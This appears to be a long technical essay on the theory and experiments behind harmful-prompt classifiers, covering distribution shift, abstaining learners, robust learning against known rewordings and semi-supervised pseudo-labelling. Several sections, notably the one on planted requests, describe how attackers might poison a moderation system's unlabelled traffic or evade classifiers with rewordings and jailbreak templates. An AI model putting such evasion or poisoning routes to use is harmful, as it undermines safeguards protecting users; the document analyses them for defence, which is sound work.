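Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (2012), proved that adaptation can be hard even when a small class contains a perfect classifier for the target and the two distributions are closely related. The total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. But they found settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled requests from the target, and the number of labels needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

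A simple example illustrates both results. Suppose there are N possible requests, and nothing about one request indicates how to label another. Half are harmful, and the labelled prompts are a random sample of them all. A new service receives either only harmful requests or only benign ones, so the learner must decide whether to flag everything or nothing. It can do this only if a request to the service exactly matches a labelled prompt. With s labelled prompts and u unlabelled requests, the expected number of matches is su/N, so traffic can replace labels in this case. If N is a billion, a learner with 1,000 labels needs about a million unlabelled requests to expect one match, and a learner with 10,000 labels needs about 100,000.

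The example works only because a request has the same label wherever it appears, an assumption called covariate shift. It also requires requests to match exactly. Real requests rarely do, so a learner must assume that similar requests have the same label, which is a form of the cluster assumption.

A common adaptation method gives more weight to training prompts that resemble the traffic. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that this can greatly improve results on one task and severely damage them on another, even though the labelled prompts and unlabelled traffic look the same in both. Suppose chemistry questions are 1% of the training prompts, all labelled harmful, and 10% of the traffic. Reweighting makes these prompts count ten times as much, which helps if the chemistry questions in the traffic are also harmful but does damage if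 they are homework.

### How much classifiers lose on prompts from a new source

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this loss using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, attacks hidden in documents, and benign text. Fomin trained linear classifiers on language models' internal activations and tested them in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation tested each classifier on new prompts from the same datasets it had trained on. The stricter test left one dataset out of training and tested the classifier on that dataset.

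In the stricter test, AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 0.996 to 0.912. This means the chance that a random malicious prompt scored below a random benign one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points for three other models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

The losses varied greatly between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The Llama classifier caught 91% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench when Fomin left that dataset out of training, but only 43% of those in HarmBench. It also wrongly flagged 17% of a held-out collection of office emails. A developer couldn't have predicted from the cross-validation score alone which sources the classifier would perform poorly on.

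Some of the features that identify a dataset probably also help to identify harm. Fomin trained a classifier on the same activations to name the dataset each prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset reduced the harm classifier's accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources, including this one, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. In the bound, removing the differences between sources can reduce D but increase λ.

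None of those methods used prompts from the held-out dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether unlabelled traffic would have reduced the loss. Markov and colleagues did use unlabelled traffic. They trained part of their network to distinguish OpenAI's traffic from public data, and trained the rest to classify content while making the two sources hard to distinguish. This improved results on the traffic whether or not the training set included labelled traffic.

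A change of topic may hurt a classifier less than a change of source. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) left topics out of WildGuard's data during training. In three of four cases, the classifier did about as well on the missing topic as one trained on all topics. The exception was copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. However, the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, so they probably shared a style and format.

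The training method may also matter. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama model on either WildGuard's prompts or the simpler prompts of another dataset, AEGIS 2.0, and included a larger model's written reasoning in each training example. The two versions performed about equally well on safety benchmarks. This is encouraging, but public benchmarks don't measure the loss on user traffic.

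*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best classifier trained on WildGuard's data had an F1 score of 88.5 on WildGuard's own test set. It scored 76.5 on ToxicChat's real user requests and 74.2 on OpenAI's test set, but between 89 and 100 on five other collections. A new source therefore doesn't always lower the score, and some collections are easier. Part of the drop on OpenAI's set may also come from the labels, because WildGuard's and OpenAI's policies treat fraud differently.

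### Requests that depend on the classifier

Users who want harmful help may rewrite a refused request and try again, so requests aren't independent. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones. If users sent them independently, the number of harmful requests would typically vary by about 32 between samples. If 20 people each sent 50 versions of one request, it would vary by about 224. The 1,000 requests would then contain roughly as much information as 20 independent ones, and a reviewer would learn little more from labelling all 50 versions of a request than from labelling the first. A developer can partly correct for this by grouping near-identical requests and counting each group once.

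The classifier also affects the traffic. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful attempts, and 80% of refused users try again. If each attempt has the same chance of being caught, a user who wants harmful help makes 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 3.6 attempts on average, and about 36% of such users eventually get an answer. If the classifier catches 95% instead, the average rises to 4.2 attempts and the share of users who succeed falls to 21%.

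| Per million requests, with 280 users seeking harmful help | Catches 90% of attempts | Catches 95% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 1,167 |
| Users who eventually get an answer | 100 | 58 |

The measured prevalence rises by about 17%, although no more people want harmful help and fewer of them get it. The earlier formulas would therefore need a new estimate of π after the change. In practice, users also learn from refusals, so their later attempts are probably harder to catch than their first.

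A PAC guarantee for the new classifier covers the traffic from which its training data was drawn. Once the developer deploys the classifier, users respond to a different set of refusals and the distribution changes. The domain-adaptation bound can't provide a guarantee for the changed traffic in advance, because the developer has no sample of it. Running the new classifier silently alongside the old one doesn't produce such a sample, since users can react only to refusals they receive.

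### Planted requests in the unlabelled pool

Anyone who can use a service can add requests to its unlabelled traffic, including people who want to influence the next classifier. Reviewers can still label a planted request correctly, but a semi-supervised method also uses requests that nobody has checked, so each planted request can affect which classifier it chooses. For example, Balcan and Blum's method discards classifiers that fit the traffic poorly, and planted requests could cause it to discard the best one.

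Because harmful requests are rare, an attacker can match the number sent by users seeking harmful help while adding little to total traffic. If π is 0.1%, the attacker needs to contribute only another 0.1%, or about 1,000 requests a day on a service that receives a million. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, that would be about 2.6 million a day, which would be much harder to send unnoticed. Limiting how much any one account contributes to the training pool reduces an attacker's influence, but attackers can use many accounts. A guarantee against such attackers needs a model of learning that doesn't assume a fixed distribution.

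### Which failures void the guarantee?

Some failed assumptions only weaken a guarantee or reduce the possible saving, while others void the guarantee. The effect of a failure also depends on whether the classifier must handle future requests or only a stored pool. When reviewers label a random selection from a fixed pool, the randomness comes from the selection, so it doesn't matter how users came to send the requests. The table compares guarantees that make no assumption about how labels relate to traffic.

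| What goes wrong | Guarantee for future requests | Guarantee for a stored pool with randomly selected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree | Weaker, because it takes more labels | Weaker, because it takes more labels |
| Users send groups of similar requests | Weaker, because there are fewer independent examples | Still holds |
| Training labels come from another source and λ is unknown | Void | Does not arise |
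| Users change their requests in response to the classifier | Void once the classifier changes | Still holds |
| Attackers plant requests | Void if they change what they send after training | Still holds |

Any extra saving based on clusters or margins is void in both settings if planted requests break the assumption behind it.

A developer can still test a classifier when its training guarantee doesn't hold. If reviewers label 30,000 randomly selected requests from a stored pool and the classifier is right on all of them, its error on that pool is below 0.01% with about 95% confidence. This costs about $9,000 at the rate used earlier, regardless of how many features the classifier uses or where its training data came from. The developer has to repeat the test as the traffic changes.

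## What can be guaranteed when an adversary chooses the requests?

The proven benefits of unlabelled traffic are larger when an adversary chooses the requests than when requests are i.i.d. A learner that sees the traffic and may decline to judge some of it can limit its errors on requests of any kind. If attackers can alter requests only in ways that the learner knows, traffic can replace an unlimited number of labels. A learner that reads a whole sequence of requests before judging them in order can make fewer mistakes than one that reads them one at a time. However, each result has a drawback, and only some help with live blocking.

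### Abstaining on unfamiliar requests

Suppose reviewers have labelled a random sample of last month's traffic, and a classifier trained on those labels is used on today's traffic, which may contain anything. If the classifier must judge every request, there is no useful guarantee on its error rate, because an attacker needs to find only one harmful request that it misses and can then send it repeatedly. If 10,000 of today's 100,000 requests are copies of that request, the error rate is at least 10%, however accurate the classifier was last month.

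*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by letting the learner abstain. It measures two rates. The error rate is the share of today's requests that the learner judges and gets wrong. The false abstention rate is the share of ordinary requests, drawn from the same distribution as the labelled ones, on which the learner would abstain. The paper sets no fixed limit on abstentions in today's traffic, because the learner should abstain on all of it if all of it is unlike anything the reviewers labelled.

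Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the labelled requests.
2. Search the other classifiers that fit all the labels for the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most unlabelled requests from today. Count only requests that the learner still intends to judge.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of today's requests, abstain wherever they disagree and go back to step 2.
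4. Otherwise stop, and use h to judge everything that remains.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of today's requests, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Step 2 needs only ordinary training software. The developer assigns each of today's requests the opposite of h's verdict, weights the labelled requests heavily enough that c has to fit them, and trains c on both sets.

The error rate is at most ε because the correct classifier also fits every label. If h were wrong about more than a share ε of today's requests among those it still judges, the correct classifier would disagree with it on each of those errors, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The false abstention rate is low because c and h agree on every labelled request, so the learner never abstains on one, and ordinary requests come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

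For example, suppose a developer has a score for each request and must learn the cut-off. Among 100,000 labelled requests, all the benign ones score below 0.4 and all the harmful ones score above 0.7, so h puts the cut-off at 0.7. Today's 100,000 requests include 3,000 that score between 0.4 and 0.7. A cut-off at 0.4 also fits every label, but it disagrees with h on those 3,000, or 3% of today's requests. With ε = 1%, the learner therefore abstains on the whole gap. If only 200 requests fell in the gap, the learner would mark them benign and make at most 200 errors, or 0.2%. Few ordinary requests can fall in the gap, since none of the 100,000 labelled ones did.

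Without the traffic, the learner must decide in advance where to abstain. It could abstain wherever any two classifiers that fit the labels disagree, but that region may contain most ordinary requests. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 proof by Kivinen that avoiding all errors while rarely abstaining takes an exponential number of examples, even for a class as simple as rectangles. If the learner instead classifies requests in part of the disputed region, an attacker can send every request from that part. A learner that sees the traffic can classify requests in the disputed regions that currently receive very few and abstain in those that receive many.

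In an experiment with images of handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues found one image of each of eight letters that a classifier misread, and added 3,000 almost identical copies of each to the test set. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides when to abstain without looking at the test set, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% on this test set. A simple version of their own approach trained a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images, and abstained on images that clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable threshold, it had low rates of both errors and false abstentions. The attack was crude, but users also repeat whatever gets through when they share a jailbreak.

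### The price of abstaining

With m labelled and m unlabelled requests, Rejectron's error rate is at most ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ its false abstention rate is at most

(2d log₂(2m)/ε + log₂(1/δ))/m.

Under this bound, keeping both the error rate and the false abstention rate of a linear classifier on 1,024 features at or below 1% takes about 620 million labelled requests. The same number would allow an error rate of 0.1% if the developer accepted a false abstention rate of up to 10%.

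Looser analysis accounts for only part of that figure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, any learner needs on the order of d/ε² labels to keep the sum of the two rates below ε, even with unlimited traffic. Ordinary realizable learning needs on the order of d/ε. Traffic therefore makes possible a guarantee that labels alone can't provide, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed in this setting, because that guarantee takes more labels than the usual one. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that if an attacker writes the test set after seeing the classifier, the learner needs on the order of d/ε² unlabelled requests as well.

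Someone also has to deal with the abstentions. The share of today's traffic on which the learner abstains is at most the false abstention rate plus the share that attackers have changed. If those are 1% and 2% on a service with a million requests a day, the learner could abstain on up to 30,000 requests a day. Reviewing that many would cost about $9,000 a day at the rate used earlier. Blocking them automatically would avoid this cost but could refuse up to 10,000 ordinary requests a day.

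The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the labelled requests, the classifier h and the algorithm. But it assumes that the moderation policy stays the same and that some classifier in the class makes no errors. If the best classifier has an error of η on both the labelled distribution and today's traffic, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below √(η/8). With η = 0.1%, this limit is 1.1%, which is 11 times the share of harmful requests if π is also 0.1%.

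The source of the labels also matters, because false abstentions are rare only among requests that resemble the labelled ones. If a developer trains Rejectron on red-team prompts, honest users' requests count as unfamiliar, and Rejectron may abstain on nearly all of them. It therefore needs labelled user requests, at least from some earlier period or from users who agreed to let reviewers read their messages. Goldwasser and colleagues mention the second case, where an online platform might have public messages that reviewers can label and private ones that they can't, but that software could still use without labels.

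Because the algorithm needs the traffic before choosing where to abstain, it suits offline monitoring. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a detector daily and flagging the rejected items for inspection. The learned rule also works on future requests if they come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, but an attacker who discovers the rule can switch to requests from outside that distribution.

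### Accepting or rejecting new traffic as a whole

Later work replaced abstentions on single requests with one decision about all the traffic. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from deployment. It either rejects the deployment distribution or accepts it and returns a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier's error on the deployment distribution must be at most ε with high probability. The learner must also accept with high probability when the deployment distribution matches the training distribution, which rules out a learner that always rejects.

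A developer could use such a test when moving a classifier to a new product, without labelling any data from that product. Acceptance would mean that the old labels are enough, and rejection would mean that the developer can't rely on them. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) defines this kind of learner and the abstaining kind for the same inputs, so a developer with labelled prompts and unlabelled traffic could in principle use either.

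The early testable learners could reject new traffic because of a tiny change, which would make them almost useless for user requests, since topics shift from day to day. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a remedy in which the developer runs an abstaining learner and rejects the new traffic only if the share of abstentions exceeds a threshold that allows for a chosen amount of change. The resulting error guarantee is somewhat worse than the best possible for testable learning.

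Testable learning doesn't solve the problem of labels that differ between the two distributions. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* proves that no such learner can guarantee an error below the order of λ, the quantity from the domain-adaptation bound. In the earlier chemistry example, the learner could accept the traffic and still wrongly flag every homework question.

### Alterations that the learner knows

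Attackers may have less freedom than Rejectron assumes. Suppose users' requests are i.i.d., but an attacker can replace a request x with any member of a set U(x), which contains x and its permitted alterations. A classifier's robust error is the share of requests that it gets wrong in at least one permitted form. A problem is robustly realizable if some classifier in the class has zero robust error.

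Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, prove that unlabelled data can greatly reduce the labels needed in this setting, even in the worst case. Their result depends on two variants of the VC dimension:

- VC_U is the largest number of requests that the class can label in every possible way while giving each request and all its alterations the same label.
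- RS_U concerns altered requests that could each have come from either of two originals, one assigned to "harmful" and one to "benign". It is the largest number of such requests for which the following holds. Whichever verdicts one picks for them, some classifier gives each picked verdict to the matching original and to all of that original's alterations.

VC_U is never larger than RS_U, and RS_U is never larger than the ordinary VC dimension d. A learner without traffic needs at least on the order of (RS_U + log(1/δ))/ε labels. A learner that knows exactly which requests can occur needs only on the order of

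(VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε

labels, and no learner can do better. With a sample of traffic instead of perfect knowledge, the proven number is larger by a factor of about log²(VC_U/ε) in the first term. The sample has to be about as large as the labelled set that a labels-only learner would need. As Attias and colleagues put it, "We are not using more data, just less labeled data."

Unlabelled traffic helps because a learner can check consistency without labels. If a classifier gives different verdicts to two permitted forms of a request in the traffic, it is wrong about one of them, whatever the correct verdict is, so the learner can discard it. The classifiers that pass this check on every request that can occur have a VC dimension of at most VC_U, and the learner needs labels only to choose among them.

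### A class that needs n labels or almost none

The gap between VC_U and RS_U can be arbitrarily large. Attias and colleagues use a class in which VC_U is 0 and RS_U is n. A learner with only labelled requests then needs on the order of n labels, while a learner that also has on the order of n unlabelled requests needs a constant number of labels.

A version in moderation terms has n topics. Topic i has a plainly harmful request Aᵢ, a plainly benign request Bᵢ, and a vague wording Wᵢ that could mean either. An attacker can replace Aᵢ or Bᵢ with Wᵢ, or Wᵢ with either of them. Every classifier in the class marks each Aᵢ harmful and each Bᵢ benign, and the class has one classifier for each of the 2ⁿ ways to label the vague wordings.

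VC_U is 0 because no request can consistently receive both labels. Aᵢ is always harmful, Bᵢ is always benign, and the permitted forms of Wᵢ include both Aᵢ and Bᵢ. RS_U is n because each Wᵢ could have come from Aᵢ or from Bᵢ, and the class contains every combination of verdicts on the n vague wordings.

For the problem to be robustly realizable, each topic's traffic must consist of only Aᵢ or only Bᵢ, since otherwise no single verdict on Wᵢ could be right. A learner should therefore mark Wᵢ harmful if it finds Aᵢ in the traffic and benign if it finds Bᵢ. It needs no labels, because all the classifiers agree on Aᵢ and Bᵢ.

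A learner without unlabelled traffic has to guess about any topic missing from its labelled examples. With 10,000 equally common topics and m labelled requests, a topic is missing with probability about e^(−m/10,000), and the guess is wrong half the time. Reducing the expected robust error to 1% therefore takes about 39,000 labelled requests, and the same requests would reduce it as much without their labels.

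The reviewers' verdicts add nothing in this example, because a labelled request helps only by showing that the request occurs. In the shattered set from the ordinary worst case, by contrast, the copies of a request revealed nothing about its label. The example is artificial, because on real topics some users have good intentions and others don't. If both Aᵢ and Bᵢ occur and either can become Wᵢ, every classifier has robust error above zero.

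### Training on the learner's own labels

When the learner has only a sample of the traffic, Attias and colleagues propose a method that resembles common practice:

1. Treat each classifier as undecided on any request whose permitted forms it labels inconsistently.
2. Use the labelled requests to learn a classifier h₁ that is accurate on unaltered requests.
3. Label the unlabelled traffic with h₁.
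4. Train a final classifier on that traffic so that it gives each request and all its alterations the label from step 3.

The first classifier only has to label requests in their original form. If its error on those requests is at most ε/3, its mistakes add little to the final error, and the whole procedure has a robust error of at most ε, even if rewording easily fools the first classifier. The result is a classifier for future requests, unlike Rejectron's abstentions, so this guarantee covers live blocking as long as attackers use only the known alterations.

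The traffic is unnecessary if the classifier only has to be accurate on unaltered requests. Attias and colleagues prove that if the problem is robustly realizable, labels on the order of VC_U/ε, up to log factors, are enough without it. In their example of linear classifiers, where inputs have length at most 1 and lie at least γ from the boundary, VC_U is about 1/γ². For γ = 0.1 that is about 100, however many features there are. The saving in this example comes from the assumed margin. Traffic becomes valuable when the classifier also has to withstand alterations.

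The guarantee is much weaker without robust realizability. If the best classifier has a robust error of η, the method guarantees only 3η + ε, using on the order of VC_U/ε² labels up to log factors. Reducing the error to η + ε takes at least on the order of RS_U/ε² labels, even with exact knowledge of the request distribution. The weaker guarantee matters when harm is rare, because a classifier that flags nothing is perfectly consistent and has a robust error of π. With π = 0.1% and η = 0.05%, the method guarantees at best 0.15%, which is worse than flagging nothing. The guarantee is informative only if η is below a third of π.

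### Altered requests in stored logs

*Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) gives a related result for altered logs. The learner has n labelled requests and n unlabelled ones to label, and an attacker may have altered every request in both sets. The learner picks a classifier that fits the labelled requests and gives each request the same label as every original it could have come from.

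The learner never finds out what the originals were. But since the classifier treats each altered request like all its possible originals, it treats it like the true one, and the true originals are i.i.d. If some classifier withstands a wider set of alterations, described below, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of wrong verdicts is at most

(d log(2n) + log(1/δ))/n.

A linear classifier on 1,024 features needs roughly two million labels to reach an error of 1%. The number of labels grows almost in proportion to d, but for the best general method that Montasser and colleagues knew of for labelling future requests, it grew exponentially with d.

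The guarantee holds only if the correct classifier gives the same verdict to any two requests that share an alteration. If an attacker can replace up to five words of a request, two requests share an alteration when they differ in up to ten words. The developer therefore needs a classifier that withstands ten replacements to get a guarantee against five. If the best classifier has an error of η under these wider alterations, the guaranteed bound on error rises to 2η plus a term of order √(d/n).

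Based on this, Montasser and colleagues suggest that developers who have altered test data in batches train a neural network both to fit the labelled data under alteration and to give stable verdicts on the unlabelled data. The network then has to be stable only near the requests in the logs, which may be easier than being stable everywhere.

### Can rewordings that keep the intent serve as the known alterations?

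The set of all rewordings that keep the user's intent doesn't meet the conditions of the theorems, though it would be the natural choice of U(x) for harmful requests. Attackers reword requests, and a good classifier's label shouldn't depend on wording.

The learner has to know which requests belong to U(x), but deciding whether a rewording keeps the intent of a request can be as hard as deciding whether the request is harmful. A program that could reliably tell when two requests have the same intent could classify a new request by comparing it with labelled ones. The set is also too large to search. If 20 words in a request each have five acceptable choices, the request has about 95 trillion versions, even without changes to sentence structure. A developer can train on a sample of paraphrases from a language model, but good results on the sample don't rule out other paraphrases that evade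 the classifier.

A more basic difficulty is that one text can express different intentions, as in the earlier painkiller example. If users send both an innocent request and a harmful one that can be reworded into the same text, the problem isn't robustly realizable. The condition for stored logs is even stricter and requires the same verdict for any two requests that could be reworded into the same text. Many harmful and benign requests could be reworded into the same vague request.

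More realistically, a developer could list a narrower set of translations into certain languages, common encodings, misspellings and known jailbreak templates. Software can generate these versions, and most of them leave the correct verdict unchanged. The theorems would then apply to attackers who use only the list. There is some evidence that real attackers are this predictable. Goldwasser and colleagues quote a 2019 study of explicit images that evade detectors. In it, Yuan and others sorted the alterations into seven main types and concluded that criminals probably rely on "a set of predetermined obfuscation techniques".

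However, attackers can quickly invent new templates, which a guarantee for the old list doesn't cover. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) treats learning without knowledge of the alterations as a separate problem. For harmful requests, a list of known disguises could reduce the labels needed to handle them, but the classifier would still have to abstain on new disguises or be trained on fresh labels.

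### Judging a known sequence in order

The third setting makes no assumption about how users or attackers choose requests, and it counts mistakes as they happen. In each round of standard online learning, an adversary presents a request, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the correct label. The adversary may choose the label after seeing the prediction, but some classifier in the class must fit all the labels so far. In the transductive version, the adversary presents the entire sequence of requests before the first prediction, then reveals the labels in order, each after the learner predicts it.

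The Littlestone dimension, L, is the number of mistakes the best learner makes against the best adversary in the standard game. An equivalent definition uses a tree in which each node is a request with two branches, "harmful" and "benign", and the branch taken determines the next request. L is the largest number of levels such a tree can have if, for every path from top to bottom, some classifier gives all the labels on that path.

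L can be far larger than the VC dimension d. Cut-offs on a score have d = 1, but an adversary can always present a score halfway between the highest known benign score and the lowest known harmful one. Both labels are still possible, so the adversary can make every prediction wrong, and L is infinite. If only 1,024 cut-offs are possible, each mistake rules out half of those remaining, and L is 10.

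Shafer and colleagues proved that, for every class with L of at least 800, the adversary can force at least √L/10 mistakes even if the learner sees the sequence in advance. For every L of at least 43, they also constructed a class for which such a learner makes at most 48√L mistakes. Seeing the sequence in advance can therefore reduce the mistakes from L to the order of √L, but no further. The reduction is proven only for L above 2,304, where 48√L is less than L.

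| Littlestone dimension (L) | Mistakes without advance sight | Mistakes with advance sight, at most, for the constructed class | Mistakes that an adversary can force with advance sight, for any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,400 | at least 5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,800 | at least 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 48,000 | at least 100 |

Some classes allow no reduction. If a class can label L different requests in every possible way, the adversary can present those requests and contradict every prediction, even if the learner has seen them beforehand.

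The learner gains its advantage when the adversary must choose between forcing a mistake now and keeping the ability to force more later. Suppose 1,000 classifiers fit the labels so far, and only one of them marks the next request harmful. The learner predicts "benign". The adversary can make this a mistake by declaring the request harmful, but then only one classifier remains, and the learner will make no more mistakes. In the standard game, the adversary can avoid this position by choosing each new request to suit the labels so far, but with a fixed sequence it has to use whatever request comes next.

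The adversary contradicts the learner, forcing a mistake, only if each label has the support of at least a share 2^(−√L/2) of the remaining classifiers. Otherwise it chooses the label that the majority supports. It starts with about 2^L classifiers and builds the sequence of requests so that a single classifier remains at the end. Each forced mistake shrinks the number of classifiers by a factor of at most 2^(√L/2). Each of the other rounds removes less than a share 2^(−√L/2), and the sequence is short enough that together they remove little. Reducing 2^L classifiers to one therefore takes on the order of √L forced mistakes.

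The constructed class works because a learner can gain information from labels that are easy to predict. Shafer and colleagues illustrate this with two ways of writing the number 53. In binary, 53 has six digits, and someone who guesses them one by one can get all six wrong. It can also be written as a string of 64 digits with a single 1, whose position gives the number. Someone who always guesses 0 is then wrong only once. Most labels in the constructed class resemble digits in the long string. The learner is seldom wrong about them, and by the time it reaches the difficult requests, it has usually ruled out most classifiers.

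### Classes with an infinite Littlestone dimension

Linear classifiers with real-valued weights include cut-offs, so their Littlestone dimension L is infinite and the √L result doesn't apply to them. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) covers this case. When the learner sees n requests in advance, the number of mistakes an adversary can force is n if the VC dimension is infinite, grows in proportion to log n if the VC dimension is finite but L is infinite, and stays below a constant if L is finite.

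The upper bound for the middle case has a short proof. The learner lists every labelling of the n requests that some classifier can produce, and predicts by majority vote among the labellings that are still possible. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them. With VC dimension d, there are at most (en/d)^d labellings, so the learner makes at most

d log₂(en/d)

mistakes. For a linear classifier on 1,024 features, this is about 11,700 mistakes in a million requests and 21,900 in a billion. Without advance sight, an adversary could make every prediction wrong.

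Most of this advantage, however, depends on unlimited precision. If a computer stores each of the 1,025 weights in 16 bits, there are at most 2^16,400 classifiers. A majority vote among them makes at most 16,400 mistakes on a sequence of any length, without seeing the sequence in advance. This bound is not far above 11,700, and for a billion requests it is the lower of the two. Neither vote is practical with so many classifiers, and Shafer and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve their bound.

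When harm is rare, the guarantee is also useful only if the log is long. With π = 0.1%, flagging nothing makes 1,000 mistakes in a million requests, far fewer than the 11,700 the guarantee allows. In a billion requests it makes a million mistakes, and the guarantee allows only 21,900. If no classifier fits all the labels, the learner can only aim to make few more mistakes than the best classifier. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the excess is at least on the order of √(dn). Ignoring constants, that is about a million extra mistakes in a billion requests, as many as flagging nothing would make in total.

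### Mistakes, labels and the review of logs

The setting fits a team that reviews stored logs in order. The requests are fixed and visible. A classifier suggests a verdict on each one, and a reviewer confirms or corrects it before moving to the next, so a classifier that made fewer mistakes would need fewer corrections.

Live blocking doesn't fit this setting, because nobody can see future requests. Shafer and colleagues show that an adversary who fixes the sequence in advance can still force L mistakes if the learner sees only one request at a time. Feedback on live decisions also comes late, if at all.

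Even for logs, making fewer mistakes doesn't reduce the number of labels, because the reviewer gives a verdict on every request. The majority-vote learner could use fewer labels, because its bound still holds if it updates only after mistakes. It would then need corrections for at most 21,900 errors in a billion requests, but someone would have to find those errors. Users who appeal against a refusal would reveal some of the wrong flags, but users who receive harmful help have no reason to report it, so reviewers would still have to look for the harmful requests that the learner missed.

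## What have experiments with unlabelled prompts found?

In experiments so far, unlabelled prompts have improved classifiers most when the developer had few suitable labels. Three studies used unlabelled prompts to train classifiers for harmful prompts, but only OpenAI's 2022 study used deployment traffic. The other two used public benchmarks and hid the labels.

### Pseudo-labels on a moderation benchmark

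A pseudo-label is a label that a classifier assigns to an unlabelled example and then trains on as if it were correct. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) tested three pseudo-labelling methods on WildGuard's training data. They kept the labels of 200 or 2,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign, and treated the rest of the roughly 77,000 prompts as unlabelled. Their classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a pretrained language model with about 180 million parameters.

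The simplest method, FixMatch, does the following in each training step:

1. Train on a batch of labelled prompts in the usual way.
2. Take a batch of unlabelled prompts, and make a lightly changed and a heavily changed version of each.
3. Classify the lightly changed version. If the classifier's confidence in its verdict exceeds a threshold τ, that verdict becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Train the classifier to give the same verdict on the heavily changed version.

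The total loss is the loss on the labelled prompts plus a weight λ times the loss on the heavily changed prompts. Prompts below the threshold add nothing to the total.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.95 and the classifier assigns a 97% probability that a prompt about getting into a neighbour's email account is harmful. It is then trained to label a reworded version harmful too, which also affects how it classifies similar prompts. If the probability is only 80%, the prompt has no effect in that step, but it may pass the threshold later, once the classifier has improved. The method relies on the cluster assumption, and confident mistakes spread to similar prompts in the same way as correct classifications.

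MarginMatch also checks the classifier's past predictions, using a pseudo-label only if the classifier has scored that label above the others by a wide enough margin over the course of training. MultiMatch gives one network three output layers, each of which learns from the pseudo-labels of the other two.

Dinută and colleagues compared two ways of rewriting prompts. Back-translation translates a prompt into Russian, German, French or Romanian and then back into English. In the other method, which they designed for this task, small language models without the usual refusals replace words that might signal harm with others that keep the intent, and lightly paraphrase the rest. The table gives F1 scores on prompts from three test sets, averaged over three random choices of labelled prompts.

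| Method | Rewriting | WildGuard, 200 labels | OpenAI, 200 | AEGIS 2.0, 200 | WildGuard, 2,000 labels | OpenAI, 2,000 | AEGIS 2.0, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | None | 0.748 | 0.531 | 0.642 | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| FixMatch | Back-translation | 0.746 | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.846 | 0.628 | 0.749 |
| MarginMatch | Back-translation | 0.767 | 0.518 | 0.570 | 0.836 | 0.627 | 0.725 |
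| MultiMatch | Back-translation | 0.780 | 0.547 | 0.571 | 0.840 | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| FixMatch | Language model | 0.783 | 0.544 | 0.670 | 0.854 | 0.595 | 0.776 |
| MarginMatch | Language model | 0.783 | 0.583 | 0.670 | 0.855 | 0.579 | 0.762 |
| MultiMatch | Language model | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.672 | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.776 |

On WildGuard's own test set, the best semi-supervised method raised F1 from 0.748 to 0.795 with 200 labels, and from 0.828 to 0.856 with 2,000. Training on all 77,000 labels gave 0.870, so the unlabelled prompts closed two-thirds of the F1 gap between 2,000 and 77,000 labels. Gains were smaller for classifying a chatbot's replies, where the best scores rose from 0.586 to 0.611 with 200 labels and from 0.689 to 0.709 with 2,000.

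### How many labels did the unlabelled prompts replace?

These gains can be converted into labels by estimating how many labels alone would give the same score. If F1 rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of labels between the measured points, a score of 0.795 corresponds to about 770 labels, and 0.856 to about 23,000. By this estimate, the unlabelled prompts replaced about 570 labels when the developer had 200, and about 21,000 when the developer had 2,000. At the rate used earlier, those labels would cost about $170 and $6,200.

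The estimate of 23,000 labels is sensitive to small errors in the semi-supervised score because the curve is nearly flat there. If the score were 0.01 lower, the estimate would fall to about 9,600 labels, and if it were 0.01 higher, the estimate would rise to about 54,000. A score from a test set of 1,696 prompts can easily be off by that much. Dinută and colleagues also tried 20,000 labels early in their research and saw no significant improvement over 2,000, so a straight line may not fit the relationship between labels and score.

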